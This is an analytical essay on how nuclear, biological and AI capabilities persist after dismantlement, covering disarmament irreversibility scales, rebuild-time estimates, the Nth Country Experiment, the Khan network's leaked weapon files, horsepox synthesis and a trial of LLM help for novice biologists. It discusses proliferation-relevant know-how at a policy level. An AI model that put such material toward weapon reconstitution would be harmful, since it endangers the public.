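# Persistence of Knowledge and Latent Capability After Hardware Is Dismantled

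## What remains after a weapon or a machine is destroyed

Rollback means giving up or taking away a capability that someone has already built or deployed, such as a nuclear arsenal or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In a surprise announcement in March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk said that South Africa had built and dismantled six nuclear devices, as Pabian recounted in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program* (1995). The country still holds highly enriched uranium under international safeguards. Pretorius argues in *Staying the course* (2024) that it would give up the uranium, and the right to enrich more, only as part of a wider move by the nuclear-armed states.

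Part of the ability to make the weapons therefore remained after they were destroyed. The common saying that nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb is roughly true, but it doesn't tell us how long the owner would need to get the weapon back. Rebuild time is the time from a decision to restore a capability until it works again. Nuclear writers call the process of restoring it reconstitution.

### Six parts of a capability

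Making any complicated object takes six things:

- materials, which go into the product or get used up in making it;
- production plant, meaning the factories, machines and power supply;
- explicit knowledge, which somebody has set down in words, drawings, data or code, and which others can store and copy without its author;
- tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, and that people learn by practice or from those who have it;
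- an organisation that hires, pays and coordinates everyone involved;
- the will to use all this, which in practice means a decision by someone with the authority to spend the money and take the consequences.

Each kind of knowledge presents a different obstacle to rollback. Documents are easy to destroy, but inspectors can never be sure that no copies remain. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London verification group VERTIC, cites the nuclear scholars James Acton and George Perkovich on this point. Their example is the weapon designs sold by the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Nobody can establish how far those designs have spread.

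The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found that even with computer-controlled machine tools, making good enough weapon parts still takes highly skilled machinists, who learn on the job and not from a manual. No government can remove that skill from people's heads without gross abuses. But people retire and die, and MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that enough such losses would amount to uninvention, meaning that a later generation would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

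### How a bomb and an AI model come to exist

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 to explode, so an enrichment plant raises the proportion, today usually with gas centrifuges. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, and running the same process for longer produces bomb material, so a civil enrichment plant always has some military potential. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.

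Once they have the fissile material, workers in most designs shape it into a core, called a pit, and surround it with high explosives that squeeze it until it undergoes a runaway nuclear chain reaction. The last stage is delivery, by missile, aircraft or artillery shell, or by civilian ship if necessary. Cliff and colleagues consider it almost a truism that getting the fissile material is the hardest part.

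Building an AI model of the sort that now writes text and software requires data, a method and chips. The data consists of very large collections of writing, images and code. The method covers the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Researchers have published part of that method, and companies keep part to themselves. The chips are specialised processors, housed by the thousand in data centres. During training, they pass the data through the network repeatedly, and after each pass they slightly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, so that the network predicts better. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned.

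Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability, so a better method can make up for having fewer chips.

Most of this fits the six parts. Data are a material, chips and data centres are plant, papers and code are explicit knowledge, and a researcher's sense of which training run will fail is tacit knowledge. The weights fit badly because they are the finished product, like a warhead, but also a computer file. They can be copied to another disk, whereas a second warhead needs as much fissile material as the first. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

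### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Diplomats have asked for "irreversible" nuclear disarmament since the 1990s, and in 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted irreversibility as a principle without defining it. No disarmament step is irreversible in the dictionary sense of being impossible to undo, because a state with enough resources and determination can rearm. The knowledge will outlast the last weapon by generations, and a civil nuclear industry probably will too. Cliff and colleagues therefore looked at the cost of reversal, an approach they took from the law professor Cass Sunstein, who had written about irreversible harm to health and the environment. They treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, based on how costly, difficult and slow it would be to undo a step.

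Their scale has five levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the state gives up | What it still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It takes its warheads apart and stops making fissile material for weapons | Intact pits, stocks of fissile material, every plant |
| 2 | It destroys the pits | Fissile material in other forms, every plant |
| 3 | It destroys all its highly enriched uranium and plutonium and lets inspectors monitor its nuclear facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, under monitoring |
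| 4 | It removes all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civil ones included | Reactors, with fuel from abroad |
| 5 | It removes every other nuclear facility, reactors included | People, records, ordinary industry |

A state at level 1 has disarmed in the literal sense that it owns no nuclear weapons, but it could put its old pits into new warheads. A state at level 5 would have to start again by constructing the buildings. The scale leaves out weapon factories and missiles because Cliff and colleagues built it around the hardest part of the job. It also leaves out knowledge, which they discuss at length and call critically important, so a state at level 5 may employ the same physicists as a state at level 1.

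Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), a background paper for a conference that the British and Norwegian governments supported, distinguishes removing a state's weapons from removing its capacity to make more. Levels 1 and 2 in the paper deal with existing warheads. A state that stops there keeps considerable nuclear latency, the technical ability to make nuclear weapons without having any. If it deliberately keeps that ability as insurance, the policy is called nuclear hedging.

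How much a given step achieves depends on what else survives. Closing enrichment plants or a pit factory does little if the state already has tonnes of enriched uranium or a vault full of pits, respectively. Cliff and colleagues compare two states that both have missiles and know-how. They expect one with pits but no assembly hall to rearm more easily than one with a hall but no fissile material, because a hall is quicker to build than an enrichment plant and easier to hide.

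Even "destroyed" fissile material can be recoverable to varying degrees. Engineers can blend highly enriched uranium with natural uranium, and anyone who wants it back must enrich the mixture again. Blending doesn't work as well for plutonium, because nearly every mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon and chemists can separate it from uranium. The US National Academy of Sciences settled for the "spent fuel standard", which means making the plutonium about as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary used reactor fuel. Burying it in deep boreholes would keep it from thieves, but the state that controls the site could still dig it up.

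Some ways of disabling a weapon are quick to apply and slow to undo. The nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn described filling a warhead's hollow pit with tangled steel wire, pushed in through the narrow tube that leads into it. The wire prevents the explosives from squeezing the pit enough for a chain reaction. In principle this could disable thousands of warheads within weeks, but to reverse it the owner would have to dismantle each weapon, cut open the pit and remake it. By contrast, the measures that disabled North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site were intended to delay a restart by about a year.

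### Parts that lie dormant

VERTIC's scale covers what inspectors can count. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, starts from the observation that a weapons complex lasts only if people fund it, recruit for it, write its manuals and persuade politicians that it matters. Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, draws on work by the sociologist Elizabeth Shove and colleagues, who describe such a system as consisting of materials, competences and meanings, and adds institutions as a fourth element.

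Materials here include the plant, competences cover both kinds of knowledge, and institutions correspond roughly to the organisation. Meanings are broader than the will to build. They include everything a society believes about what the weapon is for and whether it is legitimate, and these beliefs shape whether anyone orders it rebuilt.

The framework also describes what can happen after the links between these elements break. An element can vanish, become part of another system, as when a weapons engineer moves to a civil reactor company, or lie dormant. Dormant elements can be reconnected, and this is easier because somebody has connected them before. Ritchie therefore distinguishes weak decline, in which production and use have stopped but everything else remains in place, from strong decline, in which the materials and the people who knew how to use them are gone. A state at level 1 on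 VERTIC's scale is in weak decline on the day it finishes dismantlement. Whether it ever reaches strong decline depends partly on how much time passes.

Ritchie's main evidence is the United States in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, the Pentagon abolished the post of principal adviser on them, and the weapons laboratories lost expertise. Ritchie also counts material decline in the weapons complex, but the country kept a large arsenal throughout. So organisation and skill can decay in a state that still has its weapons, the reverse of a state that dismantles its bombs but keeps its staff. How far the decay would have gone is unknown, because the government noticed and acted to stop it. Ritchie admits that the argument is speculative, since no established nuclear power has yet disarmed, and that a state which made rearmament a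 national priority, whatever the time and cost, would probably succeed.

*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, reports broad expert agreement that on purely technical grounds no disarmament is truly irreversible. Officials interviewed and surveyed for the study, from nuclear-armed and other states, took the same view. The essential concepts are decades old, and a new generation that had lost the old skills could still build a weapon, though it would work more slowly and the weapon might be cruder.

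This finding is solid but not very informative, because it holds both for a state that could rearm in two weeks and for one that would need fifteen years.

### Working out the rebuild time

Some rebuilding steps can be done at the same time, but others cannot start until earlier ones are finished. Rebuild time is therefore the total time taken by the slowest chain of steps that must be done in order.

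Take an invented state that has lost its fissile material plant, its design papers and its trained staff. A new plant takes 36 months. Working out the device design afresh takes 6, and retraining staff takes 12. If all three can start on the same day, then

rebuild time = max(36, 6, 12) = 36 months.

Suppose a set of the design papers had survived. The state would save the 6 months of design work but still wait 36 months for its plant. Burning the papers therefore added no delay, and the redesign could take six times as long without changing the date. If the plant had survived and only the papers and staff had been lost, the state would have its weapon in 12 months, so destroying the plant added two years.

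Changing one assumption can change the estimate considerably. If the state had hidden enough fissile material for a few bombs, it would not need to wait for the plant, and the estimate would drop to 12 months, with people now the limiting factor. If instead new staff could learn only on a running plant, retraining would have to follow construction. The total would then be 36 plus 12, or 48 months, and experienced operators who needed no retraining would save the state a full year. Knowledge affects the date mainly when acquiring it is part of the longest chain of steps.

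A developer building an AI model from nothing can likewise collect data, develop the method and buy chips in parallel, but training can't start until all three are done. A developer with a surviving copy of the weights can skip all of these steps, including training, and needs only enough chips to run the model.

Breakout time, a figure often cited in news reports, is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. It does not include the additional time needed to make the weapon.

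Mayhew and colleagues roughly estimate how much time each step of nuclear disarmament adds to rearmament. In most cases, they count a state as rearmed once it has made ten or more weapons. Taking warheads off missiles adds little time. A state that has destroyed its pits needs months to a year to make new ones if it kept a working pit factory, and several years if it did not. Turning the fissile material into an unusable form adds at least two to five years. Destroying the military enrichment and reprocessing plants, along with the plutonium reactors, adds about five years, or less where a large civil industry remains. If the civil plants are also destroyed, the estimate is five to ten years or more for a few dozen weapons. They rate the closure of design laboratories as significant but do not estimate its effect in years.

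These figures are the technical judgment of one of the three, Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at American weapons laboratories, and the study gives no schedule of steps to support them. Adding them together could overstate the total delay, since a state that had lost both its pit factory and its enrichment plants could rebuild them at the same time. Their order is still informative, because the long delays come mostly from plant and fissile material, as in the invented example.

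Mayhew and colleagues also mention the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that started with almost no nuclear plants or prior knowledge and produced the first atomic bombs in about four years. That is less time than they estimate a disarmed state would need if it had kept all its expertise but lost all its enrichment and reprocessing plants. The comparison is loose, because the wartime programme sought only a first few bombs, while the estimate is for dozens. But the Manhattan Project was also an all-out national effort, and the 36-month estimate for a new plant depends on the level of spending. A government frightened enough to spend more would get its plant sooner.

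## How far written information alone takes a newcomer

In the invented example, surviving design papers saved the state six months of work, which assumes that the people who open the papers can use them. Two cases from nuclear weapons and two from biology show how often that is true.

*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) includes a briefing by James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at the Livermore laboratory in California. Frank said that after the Second World War many people believed in a secret of the atomic bomb that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". Frank allowed that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but thought most technical people would expect knowledge and understanding to be much harder to transfer. The newcomers in the experiment Frank was describing had no stolen papers.

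### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had both recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified literature. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry in Washington about which country would get the bomb next. The three had to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield. Livermore told them to imagine a small nation that wanted a few such weapons to strengthen its position in foreign relations.

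None of them had worked on weapons. Their doctorates were on radioactive decay, solids and liquid helium. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory tried not to coach them. It kept them apart from other staff and had them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expressions could give them hints. When they requested a calculation or an experiment in writing, Livermore staff carried it out and volunteered nothing more. Dobson and colleagues said afterwards that coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

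Their one big advantage over the Manhattan Project's scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. They also had two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They chose the more difficult of the two 1945 bomb types, partly because it was the more interesting problem, and handed in a final design in December 1966. The work took about three person-years, almost half of which they spent writing the reports.

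Nobody built the device. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", telling the three physicists to assume that their device had gone off and giving them the results. The laboratory's own designers had checked the work with computer codes that the physicists never had access to. The committee then held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". Decades later Dobson recalled Frank saying that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

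The quality of the design is hard to judge because government reviewers have blacked out nearly all of the evaluation. From the sentences that survive, the historian Alex Wellerstein pointed out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that two Livermore reviewers found that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with a pair of the physicists' numbers, and thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Wellerstein guessed at a yield of no more than a few kilotons, if anything, and saw no evidence that the design was a success. The 1969 report, which the Archive published in 2025, weakens that last point because Frank plainly calls the experiment successful in it, though it doesn't reveal what counted as success. A design that would have exploded with a yield well away from the prediction would fit both Frank's verdict and the Livermore reviewers'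 complaint.

The larger limit is what the experiment left out. Frank explained that it excluded engineering and fabrication, as well as the production of nuclear material, which Frank called the first major technical problem. An appendix to the original report put the typical cost of the reactor and processing plants at $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run them, including wages for several hundred people. The physicists' three person-years of work were negligible by comparison.

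They were also unusual newcomers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use a weapons laboratory's computers and technicians. They therefore had much more than a library, machined metal and electronics, which *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus, 2026) reports are enough for any country to design a nuclear weapon. Even so, they saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb design without test explosions.

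### The Khan network's files

Customers of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network could buy what the Livermore physicists had to work out themselves. Libya got a nearly complete set of blueprints and manuals for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, according to the American weapons expert David Albright in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (2008). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found no sign that Libya had done any work with them. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concluded that the country lacked the capability to design or manufacture the components.

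Iran, another of the network's customers, did better with enrichment centrifuges. Its engineers had plenty of information about how to build them, but a significant number of the machines destroyed themselves. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) attributes this to a detail of assembly so minor that people might not think to write it down. The engineers found it by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks of work. Missing tacit knowledge was only a nuisance for Iran because it had people who could diagnose their own failures, while Libya had too few such people for even a nearly complete set of instructions to help.

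The network's papers also show how hard it is to erase information once it has spread. The IAEA noted that much of the sensitive material was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized documents and more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the engineer Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, whom a court later convicted of nuclear smuggling. The files included plans for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the one whose plans were sold to Libya. Albright reported that Pakistani officials recognised the designs as their own. Swissinfo reported in *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans* that Khan denied this, telling a Zurich newspaper that neither he nor Pakistan had anything to do with what was on the Tinners' computers.

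On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the family, saying it wanted to keep the plans out of the wrong hands. According to a Deutsche Welle report from 2009, when the dispute resumed, ministers also argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons, from keeping such documents.

In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, judged the destruction of all the evidence disproportionate. It pointed out that the justice ministry had known about the plans for sixteen months, that no specific threat existed when the cabinet acted, and that the plans could have been better secured. The United States had suggested handing them to a nuclear-armed state, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors, but the cabinet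 never considered that offer. Hirter, in a chronicle of Swiss politics, recorded allegations that the CIA had demanded the destruction to protect members of the Tinner family who had worked for it.

The officials who gathered up the files in 2007 missed some copies. On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor came across a forgotten set in the federal prosecutor's own archive. It filled 39 folders and included weapon plans. The *Jahresbericht 2009 der Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen und der Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation der eidgenössischen Räte* (2010) explains how it got there. In 2006 the police were copying their final report for their own use and asked whether the prosecutor's office would like a set too. Somebody there said yes, which saved the office from doing its own copying, and the folders went into the archive because there was no room elsewhere. The officials also missed copies that had reached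 two federal courts through appeals.

In 2009 the cabinet decided to shred the rediscovered weapon plans. A magistrate wanted them as evidence, and police acting for the magistrate raided a federal police office and took a safe holding the key to the plans. The government eventually destroyed the copies, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

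The Swiss government overlooked 39 folders in a locked and alarmed building, even though it had full authority over its own offices and knew exactly which case it was looking for. Nobody had comparable authority over all the network's computers. The IAEA found that other members had weapon-related documents, some more up to date than a related document found in Iran. A senior agency official quoted by Albright thought that others must have received the digital designs, and wondered how anyone could recover them without knowing who the recipients were.

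### Horsepox and the last smallpox stocks

Written information goes further in virology because a virus's genetic sequence is a text and chemists can make DNA to match it, so there is no equivalent of the enrichment plant. In January 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta published an account of making live horsepox virus this way, using the sequence of a virus isolated from a Mongolian horse in 1976. Virologists had regarded the strain as extinct for decades. The biotechnology firm Tonix paid for the work because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for that vaccine weak and the business case weaker.

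Horsepox is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox, but is not a significant human disease. Since smallpox was eradicated, the only known stocks of variola have been in secure repositories, one in Russia and one in the United States. Governments have argued for decades over whether to destroy them. Those in favour say destroying them would remove the danger of the virus getting out.

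The argument against destroying the variola stocks in the two repositories is that they may not be the only source of the virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, a review of the field, reports that in 2014 forgotten vials of live virus were found in a refrigerator at the US National Institutes of Health after more than 60 years. The synthesis of horsepox also means that a laboratory could now make variola from scratch. The review concludes that destroying the stocks would be pointless. Two of the Alberta scientists, Noyce and Evans (2018), likewise wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that synthetic biology compromises secure storage as a way of containing any agent.

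Destruction would still end the risk of a theft or an accident at those two sites, so "pointless" seems too strong. But it can no longer guarantee that the virus is gone for good, and how much that matters depends on how hard the virus is to synthesize.

Experts disagreed about this. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* argued that the published account would be useful to a group determined to make smallpox. It quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the World Health Organization's variola committee, as saying, "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood of smallpox returning, and other virologists did not consider the work a major technical advance. Both judgments could be right for different readers. Steps that are routine in a laboratory that has handled poxviruses for years may be new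 to an accomplished biologist from a neighbouring field. The Alberta team had that experience, so its success shows that a sequence is useful to specialists but reveals very little about what a beginner could do with it.

### Novices at the bench

A randomised trial has since tested beginners directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who had access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

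All participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, then worked on their own. They had objectives but no protocols, and chose their supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The five tasks were accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its sequence.

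The main test was whether a participant completed the middle three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. No single task showed a statistically significant difference either.

The group without AI had search engines, online textbooks, scientific databases and video, and 71 of its 76 members failed. But 55% of the group grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Experts' guesses about which skills are hard to teach oneself are evidently not very reliable. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone do a task with their hands teaches some of what a written protocol leaves out.

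Several of the secondary results favour AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80% to 63%. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 stages across the last four tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached 21 of them. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI lowered the chance) to 2.62.

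DNA assembly went badly partly because the models often recommended wrong sequences and reagents. A specialist might have caught the mistakes, but a novice may not know enough to doubt an answer or ask a better question. Dobson and Selden had described this difficulty in the 1960s. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped.

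The main result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The result counts against a very large effect on novices but can't exclude a moderate one. The researchers also supplied the building, equipment and materials, and split the work into separate pieces. A real newcomer would have to arrange all of that and then join the pieces together.

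The same kind of help made far more difference on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Those tasks required only an answer, whereas laboratory work also required someone to carry it out.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and a group of OpenAI models that included o3 and GPT-4.5. They gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last few weeks. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result. A later model could plausibly change results most on the DNA task, because a wrong sequence is an information error, and Hong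 and colleagues note that specialised biology tools already make fewer such errors. They also suggest that augmented reality could help teach practical technique, and that links to automated equipment could change the results further. They caution against reading their figures as a worst-case estimate.

### Who gains most from a surviving file

In all four cases the information was intact, and the difficulty was in using it. How difficult that was depended on the field. Three good physicists produced a first-generation bomb design in three person-years, but the design was a small part of the job, and the reactor and plants would have cost tens of millions of 1960s dollars. Making a virus requires no such plant, so practical skill matters more, and a team with that skill can produce a living virus from a sequence.

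Destroying documents therefore does least to hinder strong experts, who can often recreate what they lost, and complete beginners, who couldn't have used the documents anyway. Documents most help readers between these two groups, who have materials, workshops and competent engineers but are stuck on a particular problem. Albright made this point about the Tinner files. Iran and North Korea were both struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles, and the Tinners' computers held designs for one that would fit.

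## Skills that were never written down, and whether a weapon can be uninvented

Iran's engineers recovered one missing detail of centrifuge assembly by trial and error. A nuclear weapon depends on many such details. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that losing enough of them would amount to uninventing the weapon. They drew on earlier studies of how scientists learn from one another, especially a study of a laser.

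### Building a laser from published papers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the ability to build the TEA laser, a kind of gas laser, spread from Canada to Britain. The laser worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone had managed before. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment might cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had made the simplest version could make another in a few days.

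Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, some with unpublished reports. The builders who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even a visit often wasn't enough. One British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, and they gave up because they couldn't explain why.

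Successful builders often didn't know which features mattered. Collins described one example many years later in Physics Today's *Q&A*. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold a large, heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. People who had only the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. Other builders took unnecessary trouble. One laboratory couldn't machine its electrodes as precisely as it thought the design required, while an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

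Some of the missing information was secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that articles always include enough to prove the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A visit could provide both secret and tacit knowledge, so the study can't show how much of the difficulty came from each. Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory had built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians.

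### From the laser to the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that if design work stops and the old designers train no new ones, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". MacKenzie reprinted the article with light changes in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

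The argument starts from a difference between explicit knowledge, which survives as long as somebody keeps a copy, and skill, which fades without practice and is lost when the last person who has it dies. Anyone who wants a lost skill back has no full set of instructions to follow, so relearning it may be as hard as learning it was the first time. They may not even be able to tell whether they have recovered the same skill. Some modern archaeologists have taught themselves to shape flint tools, but they can't be fully sure that they do it as Stone Age people did.

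This matters for nuclear weapons only if making them takes a lot of unwritten skill, and the wartime Los Alamos laboratory offers some evidence that it does. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new arrivals five lectures that already contained the essential idea of the bomb. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had guessed a year earlier that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems were practical, such as shaping plutonium and casting explosives without cracks or bubbles.

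Growth on that scale shows that the physicists underestimated the engineering, but the knowledge they lacked may not have been tacit. Their worst shock came in 1944, when they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many neutrons for the simpler of the two bomb designs, a fact they could write down once they had measured it. MacKenzie concedes that much of the rest might have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. The help Los Alamos got from Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, is better evidence of tacit knowledge. The physicists' early work on implosion was too formal and mathematical, and most of their intuitive understanding of it reportedly came from talking to Taylor.

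### What the designers knew

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, almost all of them American. By the late 1980s designers relied on computer programs, or "codes", of up to a million lines. They told the two sociologists that even the best codes left out major pieces of physics, so they adjusted the codes to fit nuclear test results. They thought a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it.

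Designers used judgment to fill in what the codes left out. They had a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust, and for how much temperature, age or a change in manufacturing would affect a weapon. A recruit needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the country had about fifty good designers. Another had tried and failed to write down everything a designer knows in a classified textbook.

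The factories depended on judgment too. Workers who bonded metal parts for one cruise missile warhead first had to remove all the oxide from the surface. They checked this by eye, because no instrument they tried was as good. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the flaw mattered. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore handled between 150 and 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

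These people had an obvious interest in saying that their judgment was irreplaceable and that it needed tests, since many of them were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie answers that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes, denied the role of judgment. That answers the suspicion of bias fairly well, but another weakness remains, because nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on small, light warheads. Competition to save weight had pushed these designs close to the point of failure, so small errors mattered. Older, heavier bombs tolerated larger errors, and the interviews provide little evidence of how much judgment those would need.

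### Starting again with the plans in hand

The spread of nuclear weapons is a more direct test of whether drawings are enough. If they were, later programmes with good information should have built a bomb easily. MacKenzie gives approximate dates for the first five countries to test a bomb.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | What it had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
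| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A detailed diagram and description of the Nagasaki bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Physicists who had worked on fissile material, but not on bomb design, during the war |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training, a reactor, and some shredded but legible papers on implosion |

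The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said the information from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

The British tried to copy the same bomb with help from former Los Alamos staff, including Fuchs. They could list the components and explain the principle, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode, because nobody in the British group had done that job. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the core, because they thought it was unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb and worried about what might go wrong if the crew finished assembling it in flight.

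Pakistan had similar trouble. American officials have said that China gave it a detailed design for a successfully tested bomb, but that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion.

The number of years in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Every country on the list also had to produce its own fissile material. Its weapon designers could work while the plants were being built, so their work may not have delayed the first test. MacKenzie accepts that the dates cannot show how long the design alone would have taken. The dates also depend on how urgently each government wanted the bomb and how much it spent.

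The Livermore laboratory's early history comes closer to isolating the design work. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and to American stocks of fissile material, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the bomb standing. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. That probably overstates how long newcomers need, because the laboratory had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and was trying a new material for the core.

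The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded. This counts against any strong claim that only people trained by earlier designers can make a bomb work. The teams had to relearn a great deal, but they did so quickly enough for their governments' purposes.

### Why reinvention would be easier than invention

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a pause of perhaps two generations could be long enough for the unwritten skills to vanish. A government that wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent them, even if it still had the old drawings, diagrams and parts. They gave several reasons why reinvention would be easier than the original invention.

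The most durable advantage is knowing that the weapon works, because that knowledge would survive any loss of skill. Before August 1945 the Soviet government had paid for only a modest research project. After Hiroshima it made the bomb a top priority. The American programme had also shown that plutonium would work, so the Soviet Union could concentrate on a plutonium bomb and leave a uranium one until later. The Americans had pursued both because they couldn't be sure of either.

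Some of the skills also exist outside weapons programmes. Engineers who design power reactors study how neutrons behave in uranium and plutonium, much as weapon designers do. People who make armour-piercing charges know how to shape an explosion. James Tuck, who first suggested the arrangement of explosives that made implosion work, came to Los Alamos from that field. A country that closed its weapons laboratories but kept these industries would still have people with some of the skills needed to restart a programme.

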